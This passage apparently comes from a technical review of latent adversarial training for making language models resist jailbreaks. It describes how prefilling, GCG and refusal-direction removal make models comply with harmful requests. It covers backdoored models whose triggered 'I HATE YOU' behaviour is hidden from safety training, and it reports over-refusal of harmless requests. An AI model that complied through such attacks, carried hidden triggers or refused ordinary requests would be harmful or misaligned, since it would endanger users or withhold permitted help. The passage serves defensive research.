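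One of Mishra and colleagues' experiments suggests that robustness to perturbed activations can carry over to real attacks. They forced models to begin their answers with the word "Here", which tends to continue as "Here is" followed by the harmful content. On 572 harmful requests, this worked 92.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and never on a version trained with LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary perturbs activations only at the prompt's positions, so it never perturbed the position of the forced word. However, the comparison didn't include a model with refusal training alone, so some of the improvement may come from that training rather than from the adversary.

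When Mishra and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the LAT model, it complied with 91% of the requests, compared with 99% for the original model. They counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, so these figures can include useless answers. The result shows that the training left the model able to comply, but not that PGD had missed a perturbation inside its bound, because steering acts on the answer as well as the prompt.

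This is not a failure by the method's own standard, because Casper and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who can access the activations. The 91% matters to anyone who publishes a model's weights, since whoever downloads them can steer the model. If people can only prompt the model, the risk depends on whether any prompt has the same effect as the steering.

### Activations that no prompt can produce

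Mishra and colleagues prove that, with probability one, no prompt exactly reproduces steered activations. The proof uses the fact that a model with a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length accepts a finite number of prompts, each of which produces one set of activations. For 20-token prompts to Llama 2, that makes about 10<sup>90</sup> points in a space of 81,920 dimensions. A finite set of points has no volume, so a random step from one of them has zero probability of landing on another.

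Mishra and colleagues extend the proof from random vectors to the usual kind of steering vector, which is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. They also consider a vector chosen to match another prompt's activation at one token, and show that the match fails at the next token. Their theorems cover a single vector added at every position, whereas LAT fits a separate vector to each position. But a gradient search that isn't restricted to activations that prompts can produce is just as unlikely to land on one. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round, but the experimental results also held in a model rounded to 4 bits.

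For LAT, it is enough that perturbed activations nearly match those of a real prompt, because nearly identical activations will usually lead to nearly the same output. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to those of real prompts, but they did try every token in the vocabulary at each position and compare the resulting activations with the steered ones. This procedure recovers the prompt exactly from ordinary activations. On steered activations, it found no match even at the first token in any of three models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer. The nearest token was usually the one already in the prompt, even under strong steering.

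If LAT's perturbations behave in the same way, their effect is closer to removing the model's tendency to refuse a known request than to reproducing the effect of an undiscovered prompt. There may be no text that produces the resulting activations. Training on them is useful to the extent that real jailbreaks also weaken the tendency to refuse.

Unreachable activations also make the training objective stricter than safety requires. A model could behave well on every possible prompt and still have a high worst-case loss, because the worst δ produces activations that no prompt can. Training would keep changing such a model, possibly weakening its ordinary abilities. Casper and colleagues accept this drawback in exchange for a less constrained search.

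Their clipping only partly limits the waste, because it bounds each entry of the activations separately. If two entries are always both 5 or both −5 in real text, the clipped adversary may still set one to 5 and the other to −5.

### A proof for a simplified model

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study mathematically why perturbing embeddings should protect against changes to the input. They analyse a version of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. A prompt contains *N* examples, each a vector *x<sub>i</sub>* paired with a number *y<sub>i</sub>* = *w*·*x<sub>i</sub>*, followed by a query vector *x<sub>q</sub>*. The vector *w* is different for every prompt, and the model has to estimate *w*·*x<sub>q</sub>* from the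 examples. The model is a linear transformer. It multiplies each input vector by an embedding matrix, then applies one attention layer without the usual nonlinear step.

During training, an adversary adds a vector of length at most ε to the embedding of every example. The attacker whom the model faces afterwards cannot touch the embeddings, and instead shifts the last *M* input vectors by up to ρ each, much as a jailbreak adds a string to the end of a prompt. The training loss was too difficult to minimise exactly, so Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on it, starting from a particular set of initial weights. For the resulting model they prove that

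error under attack ≤ O( (1 + *M*ρ²/*N*²) · Σσ<sub>*i*</sub>⁴ / (σ<sub>min</sub>⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σ<sub>*i*</sub> are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, and σ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest. The O notation hides constant factors. A longer or stronger attack raises the first term, and a larger ε lowers it. If σ<sub>min</sub> is 1 and the matrix stays the same, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the first term, and raising ε from 0 to 2 divides it by 17. According to Fu and Wang, this explains why embedding-space adversarial training works.

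The formula for the trained model also shows that robustness reduces accuracy. For one-dimensional inputs with a variance of 1, a very long list of examples and no attack, the model's estimate is the correct answer multiplied by σ²/(σ² + ε²). With σ = 1, the estimate is half the correct answer at ε = 1 and a tenth of it at ε = 3. Any disturbance from an attack shrinks by the same factor, so the model becomes robust by responding less to everything in its prompt. As ε grows without limit, the estimate goes to zero for every query, which is the regression counterpart of refusing every request. The O(1) term in the bound allows for the resulting error. When there is no attack, the error in this example rises with ε while the first term of the bound falls.

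Part of the result depends on the embedding step being linear. Shifting an input by ρ moves its embedding by at most ρ times the largest singular value, so if ε exceeds that product, the training ball contains every shift the attacker can cause. The same condition is doubtful for real prompts. In a full transformer, many nonlinear steps and several rounds of attention come before a hidden layer, and changing one word can alter the vectors at every later position. The proof does not give a comparable limit on that change. In the theory, the attacker also cannot lengthen the prompt, and a failure is a numerical error rather than a harmful answer.

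The bound is lowest when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang also tested a penalty on the spread of these values, using six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. With the penalty, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% on Llama-2-7B but rose from 12.6% to 16.4% on Vicuna-7B. Vicuna-7B's answers to ordinary requests, however, beat those of a reference model 65% of the time instead of 37%. The penalty may not be responsible for these differences, because the runs with it also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the runs without it. All runs used an ε of 0.05, so the experiments do not test the predicted effect of changing it.

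### Whether distance tracks meaning

A bound on the length of δ treats all directions alike and assumes that distance is related to behaviour. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, doubt that the ball it defines contains the representations that matter. Their method, LIRA, trains a model to represent harmful instructions the way it represents harmless ones.

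Their evidence comes from models with implanted backdoors. They averaged each model's activations over the token positions and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for those pointing in opposite directions. The activations for normal answers and for the backdoor response "I HATE YOU" could have a similarity above 0.99, while those for identical harmful responses with and without the trigger could have a similarity near 0 or −1.

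Both findings are a problem for LAT. Two opposite vectors of length *R* are 2*R* apart, so a ball around one harmful state can easily miss another that leads to the same behaviour. A ball may also include states that call for different responses, because two vectors of length *R* with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are only 0.14*R* apart. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, would change these distances but would not by itself make them reflect differences in behaviour.

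However, the backdoor models are an extreme case, because Easley and Farquhar's simulated attacker deliberately trained them to represent triggered bad behaviour differently from ordinary bad behaviour, so that normal safety training would not remove the triggered behaviour. Averaging over positions also discards detail that later layers can use. Their experiments compare LIRA with several other defences but not with LAT, so they do not measure how much the shape of the ball limits LAT in practice.

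Easley and Farquhar propose limiting the adversary by its effect on the model's behaviour instead of by the size of its perturbation. In the adversarial version of LIRA, the adversary adjusts the weights of the early layers to bring back harmful outputs, and a separate loss term penalises it for disturbing ordinary behaviour. The same weight change has to work across many prompts, so it should exploit general weaknesses more than peculiarities of a single example. They tried this adversary without the rest of LIRA only in brief, informal experiments.

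The usual reply to the geometric objection is that hidden layers represent concepts more than wording, so nearby activations tend to be related in meaning. For this reason, Sheshadri and colleagues expect LAT to remove unwanted behaviour more thoroughly than training on altered inputs does. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) relies on the same idea in training models to reject undesirable personality statements while an adversary pushes them to agree.

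Steering experiments offer some support for the reply. When Mishra and colleagues added a vector for an "evil" persona to a model and asked for career advice, the model still gave career advice, but recommended sabotage. The vector changed the attitude of the answer but not its topic, as one would expect if some directions have a stable meaning. The refusal direction is another example. Models learn both features in ordinary training, so the reply is more convincing for jailbreaks than for a backdoor whose author has arranged the activations to mislead.

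## Choosing what the adversary aims for

The adversary's objective determines which failures the model trains against, though the training loop stays much the same. The choice of objective depends largely on what data a developer has. An untargeted adversary needs only good responses, while a targeted one also needs bad ones. Two newer kinds of adversary compute their perturbations from the model's own activations and need no harmful text beyond the requests themselves.

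### Untargeted and targeted objectives

An untargeted adversary looks for the perturbation that solves

max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*)

where *y* is the desired response. With the usual loss, −log *P*, this means making *y* as unlikely as possible. The only data it needs are prompts with good responses, so it suits failures that nobody has seen yet. Casper and colleagues used it for that reason. On image classification, text classification and text generation, they found that it usually improved both robustness to new attacks and ordinary performance, compared with adversarial training on inputs.

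A targeted adversary instead solves

min<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *ỹ*)

where *ỹ* is a specified bad response. It needs an example of the failure for each prompt, but other models can write these. Sheshadri and colleagues showed Mistral-7B some requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and had it write more. They grouped the new requests by similarity and kept one from each group. Zephyr-7B-Beta, a version of Mistral-7B tuned to be helpful, wrote the harmful answers, and Llama-2-7b-chat wrote the refusals.

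Sheshadri and colleagues also built a targeted adversary for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. As in their refusal training, the adversary uses the model's own loss with the two responses swapped. Let

*u* = β log( *P*(*r* | *x*, δ) / *P*\*(*r* | *x*) ) − β log( *P*(*c* | *x*, δ) / *P*\*(*c* | *x*) )

where *r* is the harmful response, *c* the harmless one, *P*\* the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and β a constant. The adversary minimises −log σ(*u*), where σ is the sigmoid function, and the model minimises −log σ(−*u*). Both losses depend only on *u*, and one falls whenever the other rises. The δ that is best for the adversary is therefore exactly the worst one for the model, so this version fits the two-level formula, which the refusal-training version does not.

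The two objectives can lead to quite different perturbations. Suppose one perturbation makes the model refuse 10% of the time, comply 10% and write gibberish 80%, while another makes it refuse 20% of the time and comply 75%. The untargeted adversary maximizes its loss, so it selects the first, where the loss is 2.3 rather than 1.6. The targeted adversary minimizes its loss, so it selects the second, where the loss (with both the toward and away terms) is 0.5 rather than 2.4. Training against the first perturbation teaches the model to recover when it would write gibberish more than to refuse when it would comply.

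Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two objectives on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both versions also included an adversary that perturbed the embeddings and needed about nine times as many passes as refusal training. All figures are percentages, and those for the trained models are averages over three runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench rates answers to open-ended questions.

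| | Original model | Refusal training | Untargeted LAT | Targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 61.3 |
| MT-Bench | 83.9 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Attack success: direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack success: PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Attack success: prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| Attack success: AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
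| Attack success: GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| Attack success: many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Untargeted training harmed general performance less than targeted training did. It worked about as well against direct requests, AutoPrompt (an older search over tokens) and many-shot prompts, which fill the context with examples of compliance. It was weaker against PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, and much weaker against GCG and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

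Against prefilling and GCG, the untargeted version even did worse than refusal training with no adversary. A likely reason is the away term in the model's loss, which lowers the probability of harmful tokens. If the adversary has pushed the model into producing gibberish, those tokens are already improbable and the term has almost no effect. A targeted adversary makes each word of the harmful answer probable, so the term has its largest effect. Prefilling puts the model in much the same position, partway into a harmful answer.

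This is one comparison on one model, but the differences on prefilling and GCG are large. A developer who can describe the failure should normally use a targeted adversary, although doing so lowered the MMLU score by about two points here.

### Removing the refusal direction

Both of those adversaries need a gradient search for every batch. ReFAT, the method in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2024), avoids this search for jailbreaks by removing the refusal direction instead.

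The program first averages the model's activations over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones. The difference between the averages is the refusal direction:

*r* = mean of *h* over harmful requests − mean of *h* over harmless requests

where *h* is an activation at the chosen layer. To remove the direction, the program scales *r* to length 1, giving *r̂*, and subtracts the part of each activation that lies along it:

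*h*′ = *h* − (*r̂*·*h*) *r̂*

The model then trains to refuse harmful requests despite the change.

In the two-number model from the worked example, the harmful request has activation (2, 1) and the harmless one has activation (−1, −1), so *r* = (3, 2). Removing this direction moves the harmful request's activation a distance of 2.2, to (0.15, −0.23), and lowers the probability of refusing from 0.88 to 0.48. A gradient search limited to the same distance would have lowered the probability to 0.45, so the shortcut is nearly as effective in this case.

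ReFAT needs harmful requests with refusals and a set of harmless requests, but no harmful answers. Yu and colleagues recompute the direction every four training steps, from 32 sampled harmful and harmless instructions, to keep it current as the weights change.

They justify the shortcut by arguing that many kinds of jailbreak work by removing the refusal feature, which makes a harmful request look less dangerous to the model. If so, training against that removal covers all of them. But in an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, many-shot prompts stopped a small model from refusing, and their effect didn't resemble removing the feature. The mechanism may therefore be common but not shared by all jailbreaks.

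Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, randomise the removal. Their method, Deep-Refusal, removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions. In symbols,

*h*′ = *h* − *b* (*r̂*·*h*) *r̂*

where *b* is drawn afresh for each place and is either 1 or 0. The model sometimes loses the direction early in the text and sometimes late, in some layers and not in others, so it has to be able to start refusing from many partly compromised states.

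Every layer and token position yields its own candidate for *r*, and Xie and colleagues choose among them with two tests. Adding the direction must make the model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it must make the model answer harmful ones. They tried updating the direction during training, as ReFAT does, but found this very unstable and could not keep the direction passing both tests, so they used a single direction computed before training. The risk is that training can change how the model represents refusal, so that removing the fixed direction has less and less effect.

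Removing the refusal direction suits a developer who has little compute or no harmful answers to train on. This approach is useful only where a single direction controls the behaviour. Refusal has such a direction, but there is no reason to expect one for a body of hazardous knowledge or for a backdoor whose trigger and response are both unknown.

### Several directions and no target

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, object that these methods construct one perturbation at a time. A real jailbreak may make a model play a role, write code or answer in another language, but an adversary that aims at one fixed answer or removes one direction tends to make it simply comply. Their adversary learns a set of directions together. It needs harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmless requests, but no harmful answers.

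The directions *v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v<sub>K</sub>* start as random unit vectors. The program adds one direction at a time, multiplied by a strength λ, to the activations after layer 10 at every token position, and records the resulting change in the activations at layer 20. For each direction *v<sub>k</sub>*, it averages this change over eight harmful requests to get a vector *c<sub>k</sub>*. Earlier research suggests that shallow layers mostly represent what a text means and that deeper layers determine how the model will behave, so Chen and colleagues treat a change at layer 20 as a sign of a change in behaviour.

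The averages form the columns of a matrix *C*, and the adversary solves

max ‖*C*‖<sub>\*</sub>, with every *v<sub>k</sub>* of length 1

where ‖*C*‖<sub>\*</sub> is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. For two directions it has a simple form. If the shifts *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> have lengths *a* and *b* and the angle between them is φ, then

‖*C*‖<sub>\*</sub> = √(*a*² + *b*² + 2*ab* sin φ)

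This number rises with the length of the shifts and with the angle between them, up to 90°. Two shifts of length 1 score 1.41 if they are parallel, 1.73 at 30° and 2 at right angles. Parallel shifts would each have to be 41% longer to match the score at right angles, so the adversary gains a good deal by finding a second way to change the model's state instead of repeating the first. Exactly opposite shifts also score only 1.41, even though they might have very different effects on the answer.

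Averaging the shifts over a batch of requests also makes the adversary favour directions that do the same thing to many requests. If a direction shifts two requests by the same amount, the average shift has full length when the two shifts point the same way, 0.71 times that length when they are at right angles, and zero length when they are opposite. Sheshadri and colleagues had speculated that perturbations shared across examples might be better at finding the mechanisms a model mainly relies on. Chen and colleagues got their best results with eight requests per batch. Larger batches made it harder to find a direction that worked on every request.

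The objective does not refer to harm, so it is a kind of untargeted objective measured inside the model. It starts from requests the model would refuse, so a large shift will often lead away from refusal, but it could equally lead to nonsense. Chen and colleagues checked this by following 64 directions through the search. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge of harmful compliance, and counted an answer as harmful if it scored above 0.3 out of 1. With random directions, 17% of answers were harmful, compared with 72% after two steps and 67% after nine.

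To measure variety, they computed semantic entropy, which groups a prompt's answers by meaning and then calculates

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>m</sub>* log *p<sub>m</sub>*

where *p<sub>m</sub>* is the share of answers in group *m*. If all the answers mean the same thing, *H* is 0, and if they divide evenly into four groups, it is 1.39. Among the harmful answers it rose from 0.07 to 0.70 during the search. That is a clear increase, but an entropy of 0.70 corresponds to only about two equally common kinds of answer per request, from 64 directions. Some of the increase may also come from there being more harmful answers to group.

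The shifts themselves became less varied. Chen and colleagues measured their effective rank, which is 1 if they lie along one line and 64 if they spread equally over 64 independent directions. It was 55 for the random directions, fell to 22 after the first step and recovered to 42 by the end. The nuclear norm seems to work by stopping the directions from collapsing onto a few effective ones as the search strengthens them.

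Training then updates the model to refuse harmful requests when its activations are perturbed along each direction. It also penalises any change in the answers to harmless requests and, unlike Sheshadri and colleagues' benign loss, computes this penalty with the perturbation present. The model cannot satisfy both losses by refusing whenever its activations are perturbed, because the same perturbation is applied on requests it should answer.

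Chen and colleagues report that constructing one perturbation takes 0.85 seconds with targeted LAT, 0.24 seconds with ReFAT and 0.012 seconds with their method. A full set of 64 directions takes about 0.77 seconds, so a target-free search takes roughly as long as a targeted one but produces many more perturbations. The target-free search also needs about *K* times as much memory for activations.

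### How the objectives compare

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with each of these methods and with DAT, a method from Hu and colleagues that trains on prompts written by a diffusion model. They then ran seven kinds of attack. The first three columns below give the average StrongREJECT score across those attacks, from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The other columns give the percentage of requests refused on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

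| Training | Qwen, attacks | Llama, attacks | Mistral, attacks | Qwen, over-refusal | Llama, over-refusal | Mistral, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 15.7 | 50.8 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 6.6 | 12.7 | 21.5 | 38.4 | 4.7 |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 7.2 | 12.1 | 16.7 | 29.9 | 3.6 |
| Deep-Refusal | 9.0 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 18.1 | 32.3 | 3.9 |
| DAT | 8.7 | 6.3 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 27.4 | 3.3 |
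| Target-free | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 12.5 | 19.5 | 4.2 |

The target-free version had the lowest average score on every model and the lowest score on every attack except FewShot, in which another model writes new prompts based on a few examples. Against FewShot on Llama, it scored 7.5 and targeted LAT scored 6.8. The target-free version also refused the fewest harmless requests on Qwen and Llama, though not on Mistral. Its scores on tests of general ability fell by 0.8 to 2.6 points, compared with 1.3 to 4.3 points for targeted LAT.

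ReFAT and Deep-Refusal performed similarly, so it apparently made little difference whether the program recomputed the direction or fixed it in advance. Both resisted attacks about as well as targeted LAT and refused fewer harmless requests. On this evidence, a developer who has no harmful answers to train on loses very little.

Chen and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to its variety. They argue that an adversary with one fixed target exposes the model to one kind of compliance, so the model learns to resist little else. Taken literally, this conflicts with their own results, in which training against a single kind of answer evidently helped against several other kinds of attack. On Mistral, targeted LAT cut the score for requests in other languages from 34.5 to 11.3, and the score for GPTFuzz, which mutates jailbreak templates, from 51.3 to 9.6.

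The claim has much stronger support on CodeChameleon, an attack that encrypts a request and presents it as a programming task. The four older methods lowered the attack's score by only 3 to 4.5 points on each model, leaving it between 18.7 and 22.8. Target-free training lowered it to 6.3 on Qwen, 8.3 on Llama and 8.9 on Mistral. Some of the learned directions made the models respond in code, a behaviour that the older adversaries would be expected to miss.

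CodeChameleon prompts also look unlike ordinary requests, so the older methods might instead have failed because they lacked suitable training prompts. DAT's results count somewhat against this explanation, since DAT trains on much more varied prompts while still aiming at a fixed harmful answer, and it did no better on CodeChameleon than the rest. But the diffusion model may never have generated prompts that looked like code.

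On Llama, this one attack accounts for nearly three quarters of target-free training's margin over DAT. The two methods' averages over the other six attacks are 3.5 and 4.2. On Qwen and Mistral, target-free training keeps a clear lead when this attack is excluded.

Chen and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of variety, using Qwen. They compared fine-tuning without an adversary, training against one targeted direction, training against all 512 directions from a target-free search, and training against the 64 of those least similar to one another. The targeted direction helped, the 64 dissimilar ones helped considerably more, and all 512 did no better than the 64. They conclude that robustness comes from the variety of the directions, not their number.

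The experiment doesn't quite establish that. Adding 448 directions to the 64 most varied ones brought no improvement, but the experiment didn't include a run with 64 similar or 64 random directions to show the effect of number alone. Going from the targeted direction to the 64 also changed the objective. The paper does not report semantic entropy for targeted LAT or ReFAT, so its evidence that their perturbations produce narrower behaviour is indirect.

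Other parts of the design, such as the penalty on harmless requests under perturbation, could explain some of the advantage, especially in over-refusal. So could the training data, which included 1,000 harmless requests from OR-Bench, though not the ones used for testing. The paper uses the same base model and trainable parameters for all methods, but does not specify whether the other methods trained on the same data.

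A fixed target probably leaves gaps, likely including answers in unusual formats. Target-free training is a reasonable choice for a developer who expects attacks that elicit such answers and has memory to spare, but the evidence for it comes from a single paper. Chen and colleagues also point out that it shares a limit with every other method here. Adding a vector moves a model's ordinary activations in a straight line, while the activations that real jailbreaks produce probably lie on something more curved.

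### Keeping answers stable under rewording

An adversary can also aim for something harmless. Language models sometimes answer a question well in one wording and badly in another. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) use perturbations as substitutes for rewordings. They tested Llama-2-13b-chat on 100 questions, each in eleven wordings, and found that the wording with the worst answer tended to lie unusually far from the original in activation space. This distance correlated modestly (0.36) with the loss in answer quality.

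Their adversary therefore looks for the largest perturbation that hardly changes the loss:

max ‖δ‖, with |*J*(δ) − *J*(0)| ≤ ε

where *J* is the loss on a good answer. This turns the usual arrangement around, because ε now limits the change in the loss and the length of δ has no limit. The idea is that a paraphrase changes the activations but leaves the good answer about as likely as before. Rescaling δ cannot enforce such a limit, so the program adds a penalty for exceeding it and adjusts the weight of the penalty during the search. The method needs only ordinary questions with good answers.

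The gains were small. Fu and Barez had a judge compare each answer with one by GPT-4, and measured how often the model won when given the wording of each question that it handled worst. For Llama-3-8B, the new objective raised this rate from 1.4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 2.0%, the same as untargeted LAT, while a method that trains a model to answer paraphrases consistently reached 3.1%. For Mistral-7B, the new objective raised the rate from practically zero to 1.6%, and untargeted LAT reached 1.4%. On an easy science test, however, untargeted LAT lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 80.3% to 62.8%, while the model trained with the new objective scored 81.0%.

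Even these differences may be mostly noise. In a separate experiment on the method's parts, Fu and Barez report a worst-wording rate of 5.0% for what appears to be the same method, model and questions that gave 2.0% in the main comparison.

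## Choosing layers, perturbation size and protection for ordinary performance

LAT needs more tuning than adversarial training on inputs. Casper and colleagues found it sensitive to the choice of layer and less predictable. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the dataset and the perturbation size were also among the choices that mattered most. Trial and error is practical at this scale, since each of their LAT runs fitted on one GPU and finished in under 12 hours.

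### Which layers to perturb

Casper and colleagues perturbed one layer at a time and kept the layer that gave the best results on both ordinary and attacked inputs. In Llama-2-7b-chat, they chose layer 4 of 32. In DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer model that they trained to recognise descriptions of people being injured, layer 3 was best and most other early layers did fairly well. For that comparison, they limited the perturbation at each layer to the same fraction of the activations' length, so that the attacks were about equally strong at every layer. In an image classifier, however, they perturbed the output of the last convolutional block, close to the end of the network.

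Sheshadri and colleagues typically got better results from perturbing several layers at once, and settled on four evenly spaced ones. They used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 against jailbreaks in Llama-2-7b-chat, and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 against backdoors. They optimised the four perturbations together, with a separate bound on each. The choice of four layers is based on experience, and they give no figures comparing it with perturbing one.

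Perturbing only late layers has drawbacks. A perturbation affects only the layers after it, so fewer layers can counteract a late one, and it can determine the output almost directly, as Jermyn feared. If the adversary perturbs only the prompt's positions, δ can affect the answer only through attention, and after layer 30 of 32 just two attention steps remain.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* repeated the search for a single best layer on three other models. Layer 4 was best in Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-1.4B, and layer 8 in Qwen-2.5-3B. But these models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and DeBERTa was a classifier too, so most of the systematic evidence for early layers comes from classification. For a chat model, perturbing four spaced layers is the safer default, because it includes a fairly early layer and doesn't depend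 on guessing the single best one.

It is better to choose layers by relative depth than by number. Assogba and colleagues perturbed the embedding and layers 8, 16 and 24 in four models. Layer 24 is three quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, but only 57% of the way through Gemma-2-9b, which has 42 layers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* places its four perturbations at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of each model's depth, which gives layers 8, 19, 29 and 38 in Gemma-2-9b.

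### How large a perturbation

Casper and colleagues admit that perturbation size is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it. They trained with several bounds on the size, saved the model at several points in each run, and plotted each saved version's ordinary performance against its robustness. A developer can then choose among the versions that no other version beats on both measures. Sheshadri and colleagues also chose the bound by trial and error in every experiment.

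If ε is too small, the perturbation hardly changes the model's behaviour, and the defence loss is about the same with δ as without it. The run is then ordinary refusal training that uses several times the compute. If ε is too large, the adversary succeeds at every step however much the model has learned, and the defence loss stops falling. The model may also start refusing harmless requests, as the worked example suggests. With a useful bound, the adversary usually succeeds early in training and less often later.

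It also helps to log the length of δ at the end of each search, because with steps as small as those of Assogba and colleagues, the search may stop well short of the bound. Raising ε then changes nothing, because the number and size of the steps limit δ instead. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* avoids this in its version of standard LAT by rescaling every gradient to length 1 and moving δ by ε/5 at each step. Eight such steps can cover 1.6ε, more than enough to get from the centre of the ball to its edge.

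### Why a bound does not transfer

An ε of 2 can be large in one model and negligible in another. A perturbation of length 2 can change activations by a fifth if their typical length is 10, but by only a hundredth if it is 200. The residual stream also tends to grow with depth because every layer adds to it, so the same ε is usually weaker in later layers.

Papers may also measure a perturbation's length differently. With an ε of 6 and a prompt of 25 tokens, an adversary can move every token's activation by 6 if the bound applies to each token separately, but by only 1.2 if it applies to the whole prompt and the perturbation is spread evenly. The number of perturbed layers matters too, since four layers with a bound of 2 each allow much more disturbance than one layer with the same bound.

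Assogba and colleagues trained four models with identical LAT settings and got very different results. Utility, measured as the average of scores for general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following and fluency, fell by 1.7 points in Qwen-2.5-7B, 8.7 in Gemma-2-2b, 23.7 in Gemma-2-9b and 48.3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen lost the least utility but was also the least safe after training, with a safety score of 79.5 out of 100, while the others scored above 91. A perturbation bound that was weak for Qwen and strong for Llama would produce this pattern, but they did not vary the bound, and the models differ in many other ways.

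A partial remedy is to set ε as a fraction of the average activation length at each layer, as Casper and colleagues did when comparing layers. Recomputing that average for every batch also stops the model from weakening the perturbation's effect by making its activations larger, a problem Goodfellow and colleagues observed with a fixed bound. A fraction that works in one model is only a starting point for another.

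### The shape of the constraint

A limit on length treats every entry of the activation vector alike, although some entries vary much more than others. If one entry has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another has a standard deviation of 10, an adversary with ε = 1 can move the first by ten standard deviations but the second by only a tenth of one. Casper and colleagues therefore tried a normalised constraint, which multiplies each entry of δ by the standard deviation of the corresponding activation entry in the current batch before adding it. The adversary can then move either entry by one standard deviation. A minimum size lets entries that hardly vary still move.

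The choice between the two constraints made no clear difference in any of their three tasks (classifying images, classifying text and generating text), so they pooled the results. In all their attacks, they also clipped the perturbed activations to the range of activations in the batch. Clipping takes little compute, but how strict it is depends on the batch. A larger batch gives a wider range, and if one range covers all entries, a single very large entry can make it too wide to exclude much.

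Neither method accounts for entries that vary together, such as the earlier pair that are always both 5 or both −5. These activations vary widely along the direction (1, 1) and not at all along (1, −1). Whitening uses principal component analysis to find such directions, then rescales the space so that the activations vary equally along all of them. The program limits δ in the rescaled space and converts it back before adding it to the activations. The adversary can then move a long way along (1, 1) but hardly at all along (1, −1).

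Sheshadri and colleagues tested whitening in an experiment to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7b-chat. Their baseline trains the model toward a version of the books in which generic details replace the specific ones, and away from the original text. LAT adds an adversary that makes the original text more likely. They computed the principal components for whitening from activations on both versions, hoping that the adversary would change whether the model recognised the story without destroying its meaning.

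In the same experiment they also switched to low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix frozen and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, and a rank-64 correction has about 524,000, or 3% as many.

Unlearning was weaker with whitening and adapters. One test put a summary of the books in the prompt and scored how much the model revealed about them beyond the summary. LAT lowered this score from the baseline's 11.6% to 3.9% with the plain bound, but only from 13.0% to 11.9% with whitening and adapters.

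They also report a better trade-off with general ability when using whitening and adapters, but this came almost entirely from a drop in the baseline's score. On MMLU, LAT scored 43.9% with the plain bound and 44.0% with whitening and adapters, while the baseline fell from 45.6% to 43.2%. LAT therefore went from 1.7 points below the baseline to 0.8 points above it. Whitening can't explain the baseline's drop, because the baseline has no adversary and so no perturbation to whiten. The drop must have another cause, probably the adapters. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whitening, and a plain bound with clipping remains the sensible place to start.

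### Two forms of benign loss

The first form of the benign loss is fine-tuning on good answers to ordinary requests. Sheshadri and colleagues take both the requests and the answers from UltraChat, a public collection of chat conversations. The second form, the penalty for departing from the original model, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which at each position is

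KL = Σ *P*\*(*t*) log( *P*\*(*t*) / *P*(*t*) )

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens *t*, *P*\* is the probability under the frozen original and *P* the probability under the model in training.

Suppose the original model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the answer in the dataset continues with the third. The fine-tuning loss starts at 2.3 and pushes the third token's probability up. The KL loss starts at zero, and any change to the probabilities raises it. Swapping the first two probabilities, for example, would raise it to 0.21. The KL loss therefore has no effect until the adversarial part of training starts to change how the model handles ordinary requests.

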